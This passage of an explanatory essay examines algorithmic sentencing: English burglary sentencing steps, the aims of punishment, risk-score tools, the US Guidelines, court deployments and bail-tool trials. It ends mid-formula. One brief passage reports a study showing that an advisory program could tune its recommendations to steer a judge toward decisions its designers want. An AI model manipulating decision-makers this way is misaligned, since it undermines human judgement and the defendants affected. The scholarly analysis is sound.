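# Autonomous and advisory algorithms in criminal sentencing: what a machine would have to learn, and whether it can be trusted to decide

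## How a criminal sentence is set, and what a learning algorithm is

A sentencing algorithm is a procedure that takes the facts of a convicted person's case and outputs a sentence. A court can use the output to advise a judge, who then decides, or impose it without a judge deciding each case. What such an algorithm could learn, and from whom, depends on what a sentence is and how judges now set one. England and Wales is a convenient example because the law there sets out the judge's steps one by one.

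### One burglary, from conviction to appeal

Suppose a man called Cole forces the back door of a house with a crowbar one weekday afternoon, while the family is out. He takes a laptop, a camera and some inherited jewellery, worth about £4,000. One of the householders sleeps badly for months afterwards. Cole is 24 and uses heroin. He has one earlier conviction for burgling a home and several for theft. He confesses when the police arrest him and pleads guilty at the first hearing. Cole is fictional, but the arithmetic of his sentence comes from a real burglary case, the Court of Appeal's *R v Steven Nunan* (2025).

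Statute sets the outer limits of a sentence. Burglary of a dwelling carries a maximum of fourteen years' imprisonment, and for Cole there is no minimum. Under the *Sentencing Act 2020*, a third domestic burglary carries a minimum of three years, which a guilty plea can reduce by at most a fifth. With one more burglary conviction on Cole's record, the minimum after a guilty plea would have been just under 29 months.

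Sentencing guidelines are published rules that tie features of the offence and the offender to a recommended range of punishment. They exist to narrow the court's choice, which can otherwise span fourteen years. Some guidelines are only advisory, including the American federal ones, which were once mandatory. Courts in England and Wales must follow theirs unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice. Under the 2022 revision of those guidelines, the range for home burglary runs from a community order (unpaid work, supervision or treatment outside prison) to six years in custody, the New Law Journal reported.

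Within that range, the judge looks for the category that most resembles the case. The category depends on how blameworthy the offender was, known as culpability, and on the harm, including harm he intended or could have foreseen. Cole came equipped to break in, which counts as medium culpability, and he caused moderate loss and distress. That puts him in category B2, where the judge starts from 18 months and would normally end up between six months and three years. The judge must stay inside the range for the offence as a whole, but does not have to stay inside the range for the category.

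Choosing the category can be the hardest part. Steven Nunan committed two home burglaries, carrying a hammer in one. The trial judge treated the hammer as a weapon, which meant high culpability and a starting point of two years. The Court of Appeal looked at doorbell camera footage, noted that Nunan had put the hammer in his rucksack once inside, and concluded that it was a tool for getting in. The court lowered the starting point to 18 months and the final sentence for that burglary from 24 months to 18.

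The judge moves up from the starting point for aggravating facts and down for mitigating ones. Cole's earlier burglary raises the figure, because a court must treat a previous conviction as aggravating where it reasonably can, given the conviction's relevance and age. His remorse lowers the figure. The list of relevant facts is open-ended, because the Act expressly lets courts consider matters it does not mention. If the judge settles on 21 months, an early guilty plea then cuts the sentence by one third, to 14 months. These figures come from Nunan's other burglary, where the appeal judges went from 18 months to 21 in a single step, without assigning separate numbers of months to his record and his remorse.

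Since March 2026, the *Sentencing Act 2026* has required courts to presume that a sentence of 12 months or less will be suspended, which means the offender stays out of prison if he keeps to the court's conditions. Courts may also suspend terms of up to three years, according to the Howard League's *What is changing under the Sentencing Act 2026 and when*. Cole's 14-month sentence is slightly too long for the presumption, so the judge has to decide whether to suspend it.

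The judge must explain the sentence and say in open court that the earlier conviction made the offence worse. Cole can then seek permission to appeal. The usual complaint is that a sentence is "manifestly excessive", as the defence argued in the Court of Appeal's *R v Demi Leigh Greening*, where the judges found a five-year starting point for a burglary too high. For some offences, a sentence can also be reviewed for being too low. In the Court of Appeal's *R v Kyle McMullen* (2025), the Solicitor General, a government law officer, asked the court to review a sentence she regarded as unduly lenient. A sentence can survive either kind of review without being the only right one. The appeal judges upheld Nunan's 14 months because the 21 months it was based on was not excessive, and they would probably have upheld 13 or 15 months as well.

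### What the fourteen months are for

The *Sentencing Act 2020* requires a court to consider five purposes: punishment, the reduction of crime, reform and rehabilitation, protection of the public, and reparation to people affected by the crime. The Act does not rank them, and the Sentencing Council's *Reconceptualising the effectiveness of sentencing* acknowledges that some may conflict in a given case. Most argument about sentencing concerns four aims, which overlap with these purposes but do not match them exactly.

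Desert is the idea that a person should be punished because of what he did, and in proportion to it. Deterrence means discouraging crime through the threat of punishment. The Sentencing Advisory Council's *Sentencing Purposes*, a guide to the law in Victoria, Australia, separates deterring the offender himself (specific deterrence) from deterring other people (general deterrence). Incapacitation prevents crime by holding the offender where he cannot commit it. Rehabilitation means trying to remove whatever led him to offend.

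Four judges, each devoted to a single aim, would treat Cole very differently. A judge concerned with desert would consider the broken door, the jewellery and the householder who can't sleep, and wouldn't need to predict what Cole will do next. One concerned with incapacitation would expect him to commit more burglaries to pay for his daily heroin, and would want him locked up for as long as that remains likely. One who favours rehabilitation would see the same heroin habit as a reason for a community order with drug treatment. One concerned with deterrence would need to know whether other potential burglars hear about sentences, and whether a longer one would put any of them off.

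Suppose that Cole loses the use of his legs in a car crash a week before he is sentenced. He will not commit another burglary, so there is almost no case left for incapacitation. He still deserves the same punishment for the burglary as he did before the crash, though a judge might shorten the term out of mercy.

English law leans towards desert in setting the length of a prison term, which must be the shortest that is commensurate with the seriousness of the offence. The other aims still affect choices such as whether to suspend the sentence. The 14 months is a compromise between these aims, and nobody has written down how much weight each should get.

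### Proportion and consistency

Even a judge who considered only what an offender deserves would need two kinds of knowledge: how severe punishments should be relative to one another within a penalty scale, and what the overall dimensions of that scale should be. The penal theorist von Hirsch drew this distinction in 1985.

Ordinal proportionality concerns how severe sentences are relative to one another. Graver crimes should get more severe sentences, and equally grave crimes should get equally severe ones. *Commensurability and crime prevention* includes spacing as well as rank, so a slightly worse crime should not get a sentence several times as long. Cardinal proportionality concerns the absolute severity of a sentence, which should fit the crime. *Retributivism and Proportionality* gives the example of ten years for picking a pocket, which would be disproportionate even if every worse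 crime got more than ten years.

Even a perfect ranking of crimes from least to most serious would not yield a number of months, as burglary shows. The starting point is 18 months for Cole's category and 24 for a burglar who brings a weapon and does similar harm. In category A1, the top of the guideline, it is 36 months. A judge put two burglaries there in a case published by the National Archives, and went higher for the one that involved sentimental jewellery, clear psychological harm and two visits to the same house. Multiplying all three starting points by four would give six, eight and twelve years. The order and ratios would stay the same, yet hardly anyone would call six years a fitting start for Cole. Desert theory offers less help with the anchor points of the scale, according to Rutgers' review of von Hirsch's *Deserved Criminal Sentences*.

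Sentencing disparity occurs when like cases receive different sentences because different judges, or the same judge at different times, decided them. It violates the equal-treatment part of ordinal proportionality. It is hard to measure because no two real cases are identical, and judges surveyed about a made-up case may not try very hard. *Noise in judicial decision-making* (Uhl and Pickett, 2025) avoids both problems by using Poland's examination for early-career judges. The 232 candidates read the same court file of more than 100 pages, had six and a half hours to sentence the same defendant, and knew that their careers depended on the result.

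The University of Cambridge's Institute of Criminology, where Uhl is a doctoral student, reports that 54% of these candidates chose a suspended prison term, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Prison terms ranged from a few months to several years. One candidate gave probation for the same burglary that another punished with a year in prison.

These candidates were at the start of their careers and were not sentencing real defendants. Experienced judges working under a detailed guideline may well agree more often. But older figures from real cases suggest that the problem persists. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* compared judges within 159 American federal courthouses that assign cases at random. In 44 of them, the harshest judge's median sentence was more than two years longer than the most lenient judge's. Comparing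 only the two extremes in each courthouse exaggerates the typical gap, since some judge will be the harshest by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a difference of two years.

Sentencing disparity is a major reason for the appeal of algorithms, because a fixed program can return the same sentence whenever it receives the same facts. But this kind of consistency is easy to achieve, since even a program that gave every burglar ten years would have it.

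### How a program learns from cases

A programmer could write the guideline out as code. A learning algorithm instead derives a rule from examples. In supervised learning, the kind relevant here, each example has features and a target. The features are the facts given to the algorithm, such as the value of the goods stolen or the number of previous convictions. The target is the quantity the algorithm is trained to predict. Training cases are past examples for which somebody has recorded both.

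Take several thousand past burglaries as training cases and the length of the prison term as the target. The simplest kind of rule gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. The algorithm tries a set of weights, compares its predictions with the recorded sentences, and adjusts the weights to shrink the gaps, until further adjustment stops helping. Its designers then check the rule on cases that they kept out of the training. With invented weights, the finished rule might look like this:

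months = 10 + 4 (if he brought a tool) + 1 (for each £1,000 stolen) + 3 (if he has burgled a home before) − 7 (if he pleaded guilty early)

For Cole, the sum is 10 + 4 + 4 + 3 − 7 = 14. More powerful methods replace the sum with a much more complex rule, which can, for example, give more weight to a tool when someone is at home. They still search for the rule that best reproduces the recorded target.

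Now keep the cases, the features and the method, and change only the target. In place of the sentence, record whether each burglar was back under arrest within two years: 1 for yes, 0 for no. A common technique for yes-or-no targets is logistic regression, which Ugwudike (2025), in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, identifies as the basis of some of the tools now in use. It computes a weighted total *s*, much as before, and converts it into a probability:

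p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

If Cole's total comes to 0.4, his probability of rearrest comes to about 0.6.

Each weight now reflects how a fact affects the predicted risk of rearrest instead of the predicted sentence. The jewellery, which added months to the sentence, may be almost useless for predicting whether Cole will be arrested again. His age may even have the opposite effect. Young people reoffend more often than older people, so being 24 will tend to raise his predicted risk, whereas judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. In *Greening*, the Court of Appeal mentioned that the defendant was young as soon as it had found the starting point too high. Whoever chooses the target decides what the algorithm will learn, since the algorithm cannot tell which target is closer to justice.

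The recorded target can also differ from what its designers care about. They want to predict crime, but they have records of arrests. Ugwudike points out that where the police arrest Black people disproportionately, a tool trained on those arrests is likely to infer that Black people are more prone to crime.

### Why a risk score is not a sentence

Most of the software that now informs judges at sentencing predicts rearrest. These risk assessment tools, such as Britain's OASys and America's COMPAS, estimate how likely a person is to reoffend but do not output a sentence. Their inputs typically include age, gender and criminal record, and often housing, employment and drug use. In the UK, the score goes into a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer also recommends a sentence.

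Suppose Cole's report gives him a 60% chance of being rearrested within two years. If the tool is accurate, about 60 in every 100 people who resemble him are rearrested in that time. As Ugwudike stresses, the court cannot learn from this figure whether Cole will be one of them.

The figure also does not specify a punishment. A persistent shoplifter might score 60% too, and no one thinks that he and Cole should therefore serve the same term. If two men commit identical burglaries and score 60% and 20%, a judge guided by desert would give them the same sentence. A judge guided by incapacitation would give them different sentences, but she could not work out the lengths from the scores alone. She would need to know how much crime each extra month in prison prevents, including the effect of prison on a man's chances after release, which is a hard question of fact that Cole's score does not answer.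 She would also have to decide how many months of someone's liberty a prevented burglary is worth, which is a value judgement that no quantity of arrest records contains.

Predicting that someone is 60% likely to be rearrested is therefore a different task from setting a sentence of 14 months, and a more accurate prediction would not produce the sentence. To set the sentence, an algorithm would need a target that represented the right sentence, and someone would have to record that target for many cases. Past judges' sentences are available, but the Polish candidates could not agree on a sentence for the same defendant. Members of the public could rank burglaries by seriousness, but a ranking would not give the length of a sentence. Court and police records show what happened to offenders afterwards, but not what they deserved. Which target, supplied by whom, would let an algorithm set Cole's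 14 months on its own?

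## Advisory and autonomous use, and what advice does to judges

A program might print "14 months" for Cole on a sheet that the judge glances at and puts aside, or it might send the figure straight to the prison. Courts could adopt many arrangements between these two. Whether a given arrangement counts as advice or as a machine passing sentence depends largely on what people do with the figure.

### When the output is the sentence

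Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, considers the use of an algorithm autonomous if its output ordinarily determines the sentence. In his example, someone enters the type of offence and details about the offender, the program returns "four months imprisonment", and the court imposes that sentence. "Ordinarily" allows for exceptions, so a court that corrected one machine sentence in fifty would still be using the algorithm autonomously.

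The possible arrangements differ in what it would take for Cole to get some other sentence.

| Arrangement | What happens to the 14 months | What it takes to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Information on request | The judge can look up what similar burglars received, if she wants to | Nothing |
| Recommendation | The judge sees the figure before she decides | A different view of the case |
| Default | The figure stands unless the judge departs from it | Written reasons |
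| Sentence open only to appeal | The court imposes the figure without a judge | A successful appeal |
| Sentence with no human review | The court imposes the figure, and nobody may reconsider it | A pardon or a new law |

An algorithm is advisory when it gives a judge information or a recommendation. It is autonomous when the court imposes its sentence without a judge looking at it first, even if Cole can appeal. A default sentence could be either, depending on how often judges depart from it. If they depart in forty cases out of a hundred, the default is strong advice, but if they depart in two, it is autonomous by Thomsen's test.

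How much an appeal would help Cole also depends on the kind of appeal. Under the English "manifestly excessive" standard, no human would ever consider whether 12 months would have been a better sentence for him than 14. An appeal in which a judge sentenced him afresh would help him much more, but it would also use up much of the time the algorithm was supposed to save.

A judge may have final authority over a decision but never exercise it. In Zakon.kz's *Может ли ИИ заменить судей в Арбитражном суде* (2026), Yevgeny Bolgert, a Kazakh member of parliament, says that AI drafts standard decisions in the most common kinds of case in his country's courts, and that a judge then proofreads the draft, decides and signs. He did not say whether any of these are criminal cases.

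Suppose sentencing followed the same routine, and a judge had signed 500 drafts in a row. She may have read every file, reached her own view, and found each time that the draft matched it, or she may have only checked the spelling. We couldn't tell which from her signatures. We would need to know whether she would also have signed a different draft, such as one that gave Cole 24 months. Researchers can't slip false sentences into real cases to find out, but they can withhold the output in a random half of cases and see whether the decisions change. A team in Wisconsin tested a bail tool this way.

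People may also decide a great deal before the program runs. Thomsen points out that the algorithm would not choose the charge, and prosecutors can often charge the same wrongdoing as several different offences with very different penalties. A judge would also decide whether there are mitigating circumstances and enter that into the program. Thomsen cannot conceive of a plausible system without substantial judicial involvement of this kind.

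The dispute over Steven Nunan's hammer shows how such an input can change a sentence. A program that applied the guideline without error could have given him 24 months or 18, depending on whether someone ticked "weapon" or "tool".

Whether the program is then really an adviser depends on whether the person entering the facts can see how they affect the sentence. A judge who doesn't know the effect of her answer is only finding a fact, but one who knows that "weapon" adds six months can choose the sentence first and then give the answer that produces it, so she still decides the sentence. Prosecutors could do much the same through their choice of charge, which they rarely have to explain in open court. Taking the sentence away from judges could therefore shift some of their discretion to prosecutors, whose use of it is harder to see.

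Thomsen wrote in 2020 about programs that need people to enter values. Courts have since begun to use software that reads the case material itself, and such a program could estimate whether Cole is remorseful. Whoever designs the system therefore chooses how much human judgement remains in the inputs, and that amount may shrink.

### When a formula bound federal judges

*A Replacement for Justitia's Scales?* (Donohue, 2019) describes three roles that a machine can play in sentencing. A manipulator sways the judge through how it presents information, a master takes over her decision, and a mentor informs a decision that remains hers. The paper's example of a master is the US Sentencing Guidelines, which bound federal judges from the late 1980s until 2005 with paper tables rather than a computer. Donohue calls them algorithms written by a committee.

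In 1984 Congress set up a commission to write sentencing tables that would reduce disparity. The commission assigned the first drafts to two committees with opposite philosophies. One of them, the Crime Control committee, wanted a system built on incapacitation and deterrence. It had data on much of the federal justice system but found the task too large for the available methods and time, and never produced a workable draft.

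The Just Deserts committee tried to list every harm that a crime could cause and put a number on each one. Under its July 1986 draft, users had to take the fourth root of the property damage, so a loss of $64,000 would count for only twice as much as a loss of $4,000. Several commissioners thought this unworkable, including Stephen Breyer, then an appeal judge and later a Supreme Court justice. The commission had tried to work from outcomes and from a theory of desert, but its final tables were simpler and relied largely on the sentences judges had passed before.

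Under the finished system, the charge set a starting point, and at the sentencing hearing the judge established further facts that moved the figure up or down. The tables then gave her a range whose top could generally be no more than a quarter above its bottom, so a range that began at 40 months would usually end at 50 or sooner. By comparison, the English range for Cole's category runs from six months to three years.

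The Guidelines were very nearly an autonomous system by Thomsen's test. A judge did the calculations and announced the result, though she could choose a sentence within the range and had a limited power to depart from it. But in an ordinary case the tables determined most of the sentence, and Donohue describes the judge's only task as entering data into them.

The Supreme Court ended this in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury had convicted Freddie Booker of a crack cocaine offence, and the tables allowed at most 262 months, just under 22 years, for the quantity the jury found. At sentencing, the judge found that Booker had dealt in a good deal more and had obstructed justice. The judge needed only to find these facts more likely than not. The tables then required at least 30 years, and the judge sentenced Booker to 30 years.

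The Court held that this violated his right to a jury trial. It objected to how the facts were found, not to the formula itself, and it could have kept the Guidelines binding by having juries find the facts that raised the sentence. Instead, in an opinion by Breyer, it made the Guidelines advisory. An American court bound by an algorithm would face the same difficulty. A jury would have to find, or the defendant admit, any fact other than a previous conviction that could raise the required sentence above what the verdict supports.

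Federal courts often sentenced outside the range once they were free to do so. Donohue cites official figures from 2018 in which about half of all sentences fell outside it. Not all of those sentences reflect a judge's disagreement with the tables, because prosecutors request many lower sentences, for instance to reward defendants who cooperate. Donohue also cites evidence that differences between judges grew after *Booker*, as one would expect if the binding rule had been keeping their sentences similar.

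Donohue takes the period as a warning against any mandatory algorithm. He argues that judges objected less to the accuracy of the Guidelines than to their own loss of discretion. But some of their complaints were about the Guidelines' particular tables. These kept judges from considering how much the victim had actually suffered or the defendant's background as a whole, and allowed sentences other than prison only for the most minor offences. A better-designed algorithm could use more facts and offer a wider choice of sentences.

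Judges also objected that the Guidelines applied one balance between the aims of punishment to everybody. They wanted to weigh those aims afresh for each defendant, but Congress had asked for a single balance. If one judge may give more weight to Cole's addiction and another to the householder's sleepless nights, two defendants like Cole will serve different terms. No formula can satisfy the judges without giving up some of the consistency it was meant to provide.

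### Advice that pulls and advice that informs

Most sentencing software today does not bind anyone. Donohue worries that it causes anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has already seen. Guidelines also cause anchoring by giving the judge a number to start from, which he calls starting-point anchoring. He fears that a risk score will instead cause philosophy anchoring, in which the judge fixes on one aim of punishment and neglects the rest.

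COMPAS, for instance, shows the judge three bar charts, each with a score from one to ten. If Cole scored eight, the judge's attention would shift to the risk of another burglary, and away from the family's jewellery or the case for drug treatment. Developers built such forecasts for bail and parole decisions, but states began using them in sentencing, starting with Virginia in 1994. Wisconsin's highest court has allowed this so long as the judge does not rely on the score alone.

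Donohue gives three reasons to think this kind of anchoring is more dangerous than the older kind: the tool returns one definite answer, its sophistication makes the judge less likely to override it, and it serves only incapacitation. The third reason depends on what the tool is trained to predict. A program that learned from past sentences would return a number of months that already mixes all four aims of sentencing, and it would anchor the judge much as a guideline does. The claim about overriding is a prediction, and there is evidence on it from real courts.

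A designer might even exploit advice's influence on judges. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, show mathematically that a program that has learned how a particular judge responds to advice could, under some conditions, adjust its recommendations so that the judge's final decisions are the ones its designers want.

The mentor in Donohue's scheme begins as a searchable collection of past sentences. A judge sentencing a young man who robbed a shop with a knife but hurt no one could look up earlier cases with a similar crime, a similar offender or both. She decides what counts as similar. American courts have made little use of these systems, partly because judges and their staff had to type in the data, and critics doubted that the cases entered were representative. Donohue suggests that speech recognition and software that parses court documents would remove much of this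 labour.

He also imagines an assistant that warns the judge, without being asked, when she departs from her own past practice or regularly departs from that of her colleagues. The warnings might reveal a bias she has never noticed, but they might also wear her down. If she has to dismiss a warning every time she is lenient, she has an incentive to stop being lenient, even if nobody has ordered her to, and the average of her colleagues' sentences becomes, in effect, a default.

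### What courts use in 2026

Some Chinese courts already have software that compares a case with earlier ones and suggests a sentence. Some systems also raise an alert when the sentence in a judge's draft differs greatly from those in similar cases. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court declared that AI may assist judges but may not decide in their place. These systems are therefore officially advisory, but how free judges are to disregard them in practice depends on who sees the alerts and whether ignoring them can harm a judge's career.

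In 2020, courts in the Malaysian states of Sabah and Sarawak began testing a program that recommended sentences for drug possession and rape. It had learned from past cases, and judges remained free to depart from its recommendations. Malaysiakini's *司法机关将发AI新实务指示，规范律师法庭官员使用* (2026) reports a speech in which the country's current Chief Justice, Wan Ahmad Farid, said that technology can speed up the courts but must never replace human judgement, least of all where a judge exercises discretion. His example was Malaysia's abolition in 2023 of the mandatory death penalty, a simple formula that set the sentence from the conviction alone. Abolition let judges take account of individual circumstances.

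Abu Dhabi has the newest system. WAM's *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026), an announcement by the Emirati state news agency, describes an assistant for prosecutors and criminal courts that analyses certain types of case, recommends decisions and drafts judgments with references to statutes and precedents. The recommendations are not binding, and a human makes the final decision. The department calls the platform the first integrated system of its kind in the world. Malaysian and Chinese courts were doing similar work years earlier, so that claim must depend heavily on the word "integrated".

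The announcement describes prosecutors and judges using the same assistant. Agreement between a prosecutor and a judge is some evidence that their view of a case is sound if they reached it independently, but much weaker evidence if both began from the same program's recommendation. An error in the program could then pass two human checks instead of one.

As of late 2026, no court is publicly known to practise autonomous sentencing. Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) carries the abstract of a comparative study by the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira, who describes court tools ranging from evidence summaries to sentencing recommendations and draft judgments. Chakravarti writes in *AI is showing up in court cases* (2026) that AI judges "may still be in the realm of science fiction", though some judges are experimenting with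 AI to formulate rulings.

That conclusion, however, is about the formal rules. Officials in Abu Dhabi and Beijing can truthfully say that a person makes every decision. But applying Thomsen's test would require figures on how often that person departs from the recommendation and how they would have decided without it.

### Whether judges follow the score

Researchers do have figures of this kind for risk assessment tools, mostly from bail hearings. A judge deciding bail has to predict whether someone will come back to court and stay out of trouble, which is what the tool estimates, so she might rely on it more than she would when deciding a sentence.

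A 2011 Kentucky law made the risk score something close to a default. Judges had to consider the score before setting bail, and the law presumed that people who scored low or moderate would be released without a money payment. A judge could depart from the presumption by giving a reason. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail markedly at first, but the number of people released rose only a little, and over time the judges drifted back towards their old habits. Having to give a reason did not keep them to the presumption for long, perhaps because a brief reason is easy to give.

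In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score at sentencing for people convicted of certain nonviolent crimes, hoping to keep the least risky out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give harsher sentences to people with high scores and milder ones to people with low scores. But judges systematically departed from the scores by being lenient with young defendants. Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. Xu and Dean summarise this as "little overall impact" on judges' final decisions. That is fair for the totals, but it leaves out that some defendants went to prison for longer because of their scores, while others received lighter sentences.

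Leniency towards young defendants may not show that judges use advice badly. Youth raises a risk score, but many judges count it in a defendant's favour. A judge who knows the score and still shortens a young man's sentence may understand the prediction but have an aim other than protecting the public. She has failed to use good information if public protection is all that counts, but she may have got the sentence right if it also matters what the defendant deserves.

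Neither Kentucky nor Virginia assigned scores at random, so other changes in those states could have affected the results. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report what they believe to be the first randomised trial of a risk score's effect on real judges' decisions. The trial tested a bail tool called the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing a court date and committing a new crime, each from one to six, and to give a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A second set of rules turns the scores and flag into a recommendation.

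A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived. The judge received a printout with the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. She then decided whether to release the person on a signature, which costs nothing, or to demand a cash bond. The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases.

| | No printout (943 cases) | Printout (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 74.8% | 74.4% |
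| Cash bond of up to $1,000 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bond | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Later missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Later committed a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| Later committed a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are almost the same. The printout also made little overall difference when Imai and colleagues compared people who had the same scores. They needed this comparison because similar totals could hide a reshuffle like the one in Virginia, where judges treated some people more harshly and others more gently.

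They also found that the judge set stricter bail for people with higher scores even when she had not seen the scores. Presumably she was reacting to some of the same facts that the scores were based on. Someone who looked only at the cases in which she saw the scores might easily have concluded that she was following them. High agreement between a judge and an algorithm is therefore poor evidence that the algorithm is determining the judge's decisions.

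Imai and colleagues saw hints that the printout affected decisions about women and men differently. Among women, the share released on a signature was 79% without the printout and 84% with it, and among men it was 74% and 72%. With only 400 women in the sample, the five-point gap among them could easily be chance. The overall result may also understate the tool's influence, because a judge who sees the printout in half her cases can learn which factors it counts for and against a defendant and apply that to the other half.

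A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that the recommendations had not measurably improved the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, whether or not she had the printout. Paying little attention to the tool therefore seems to have done little harm to her decisions, at least in that county.

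These results count against Donohue's prediction that a sophisticated tool would discourage overrides. But the tools were fairly simple, and a judge might defer more to a program that produced fluent written arguments for its recommendations. The results also don't rule out a subtler shift in what judges think about. Donohue mentions an experiment by the law professor Sonja Starr, which suggested that a quantified risk assessment may change the weight people give to different considerations in sentencing.

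Algorithmic advice changes people's decisions more in laboratory experiments than in courtrooms. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) asked 1,096 people online to each estimate the risk of releasing 50 real defendants before trial. One group made an estimate, always saw the algorithm's figure, and could then revise their own. They accepted the advice 30.5% of the time. Another group saw the figure only when a second program predicted that it would improve on their estimate, which happened in about 37% of cases. They accepted it 73.5% of the time.

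Most of the increase in acceptance seems to have come from showing the figure less often, whatever its quality. A third group received advice about as sparingly, but in cases chosen at random, and still accepted it 68.3% of the time. This makes it doubtful that people recognise good advice when they get it. People who see a number on every file may stop looking at it, which would also fit what happened in Kentucky.

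The well-chosen advice did improve accuracy. People who decided alone were off by 44 percentage points on average. Those who always saw the algorithm's figure were off by 42, as were those who saw it at random, while those who saw it when it was likely to help were off by 38. Even advice that improves accuracy can shift errors from one group of people to another. Compared with people who had no advice, those who got the well-chosen advice raised far fewer false alarms about harmless defendants (23% against 53%) but missed more of the defendants who went on to break their release terms (51% against 36%).

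Noti and Chen also re-examined an earlier experiment in which people made their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's. In 36% of cases the person's estimate was closer to the truth than the algorithm's, and in about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's figure made the person's final answer worse. So people gave the figure some weight but were not good at telling when to trust it. The participants were online workers whose answers affected nobody's liberty, and real judges may be more stubborn or more careful.

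This evidence suggests that judges use risk scores selectively. They defer to the score in some cases, resist it when it conflicts with an aim they care about, and pay less attention to it as the novelty fades. A recommended sentence might influence them more. A judge who reads that Cole has a 60% chance of rearrest must still decide what to do about it, using everything else she knows about him. If she reads "14 months", she already has an answer and needs to work out her own only if she disagrees. The closest existing evidence comes from the advisory federal Guidelines. Half of sentences stay inside the recommended range, but this doesn't show how much the Guidelines influence judges, because nobody knows how many of those sentences would have fallen there anyway. A court could test the effect with Dane County's design, by giving judges the recommended term in a randomly chosen half of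 their cases and comparing the sentences.

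## Learning from the sentences judges have already passed

The simplest target for a sentencing algorithm is the sentence that a judge gave. Courts record the sentence in every case, usually with some account of the facts, so much of the training data already exists. The formula that gave Cole 10 + 4 + 4 + 3 − 7 = 14 months used weights meant to reproduce the sentences earlier burglars had received. Similarly, the American commission of the 1980s fell back on past practice when it could not make a theory of punishment work.

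### The case for copying judges

The legal philosopher Vincent Chiao, in *Predicting Proportionality* (2018), defends this kind of copying. His program would predict what a judge in the same jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence for the case at hand. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A sentence should be proportionate to the crime, and the law often leaves each judge to decide what that means in a particular case.
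2. Judges use this discretion in ways that are sometimes arbitrary or biased.
3. The facts fix what is proportionate, so two cases cannot call for different sentences unless they differ in some fact.
4. Judges respond to the facts regularly enough for a program to predict their sentences.
5. The program can do this even if nobody has settled what punishment is for.
6. Giving judges the prediction would therefore make sentencing less arbitrary without waiting for philosophers to agree.

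Chiao points out that even if the facts of a case fix the right sentence, a claim philosophers call supervenience, there may be no pattern across cases, since each case might follow its own rule. Any pattern has to come from how judges behave. He would find it surprising, and rather disturbing, if the facts of cases didn't help predict the sentences judges pass.

The program could do without a theory of punishment. Someone can predict how a committee will vote without knowing which side has the better arguments, and a program could predict Cole's sentence even if nobody had decided whether desert matters more than deterrence. This is convenient in England, where the law lists five purposes of sentencing and doesn't rank them. But the program would still apply a ranking, because its predictions would reflect whatever weight judges have given to a burglar's addiction or to the safety of householders,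 and nobody would have had to defend that weight.

Chiao also thinks that copying is compatible with moral particularism, the view that a fact can count one way in one case and the opposite way in another. Going back to the house the next day would make Cole's crime worse if he went to take the television, but less serious if he went to return the jewellery. *Sentencing by Computer* (Bagaric and Wolf, 2018) proposes a program with a constant set of factors and weights, and Chiao objects that this treats sentencing as adding up factors. A program trained on past cases could learn to treat the two kinds of visit differently, but only if enough of those cases involved burglars who brought things back.

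He proposes all this as advice, partly because a judge who can depart from the figure is less constrained by how the prosecutor framed the charges. *Seeing Eye to AI*, a University of Otago dissertation on New Zealand, also proposes a modest program, which would tell a judge how her colleagues had reacted to similar situations without trying to reproduce their moral reasoning. Such advice can be useful even if her colleagues were often wrong, because she can treat it as evidence and disagree. Letting a program decide also requires assuming that the sentence judges would probably give Cole is the one he ought to get, and most objections to imitation are objections to that assumption.

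### How close the programs come

Researchers can test whether judges are predictable enough. Rodger, Lensen and Betkier (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand*, collected 302 assault decisions with sentences ranging from nothing to fourteen and a half years. They deleted the penalty from each document and counted the remaining words and short phrases, giving extra weight to the rarer ones. A program then learned how many months each word or phrase should add to or subtract from the predicted sentence. This method is crude by 2026 standards, but anyone can inspect the resulting list of phrases.

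The researchers tested the program on a quarter of the decisions, which they had held back. Its predictions differed from the judges' sentences by 11.76 months on average. Its R² was 0.524, so its squared error was about half what it would have been from predicting the average sentence every time.

That is a respectable statistical result for a first attempt, but errors of this size would be frightening for a defendant. The program could easily have given one year or three to a man whose judge gave him two, and for some people the error would have been much larger than average. On the decisions it had trained on, the program missed by only 6.05 months, so it had probably learned details peculiar to individual cases along with general patterns. For instance, the word "taxi" lengthened the predicted sentence, while "ambulance" and "spoon" shortened it.

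Even the 11.76-month figure may overstate the program's accuracy, because the program read what judges had written to explain their sentences, and those documents contain legal conclusions as well as facts. For example, "band 4", which marks a higher range of starting points, added more months than "band 3". A judge who has put an assault in band 4 has already done a good part of the sentencing. A program that replaced her would have to reach such conclusions itself from the evidence.

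Two Chinese projects from 2025 used much more data, and formulas that follow the steps a Chinese court takes. Both predict sentences for intentional injury. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Judicial Sentencing Prediction Based on Hybrid Models and Two-Stage Learning Algorithms*, took 87,588 judgments about minor injuries and 9,228 about serious ones, all from 2019 to 2024. Slightly simplified, their formula is:

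months = (start + months for extra victims) × (1 + p₁)(1 + p₂)… × (1 + q₁ + q₂ + … + e)

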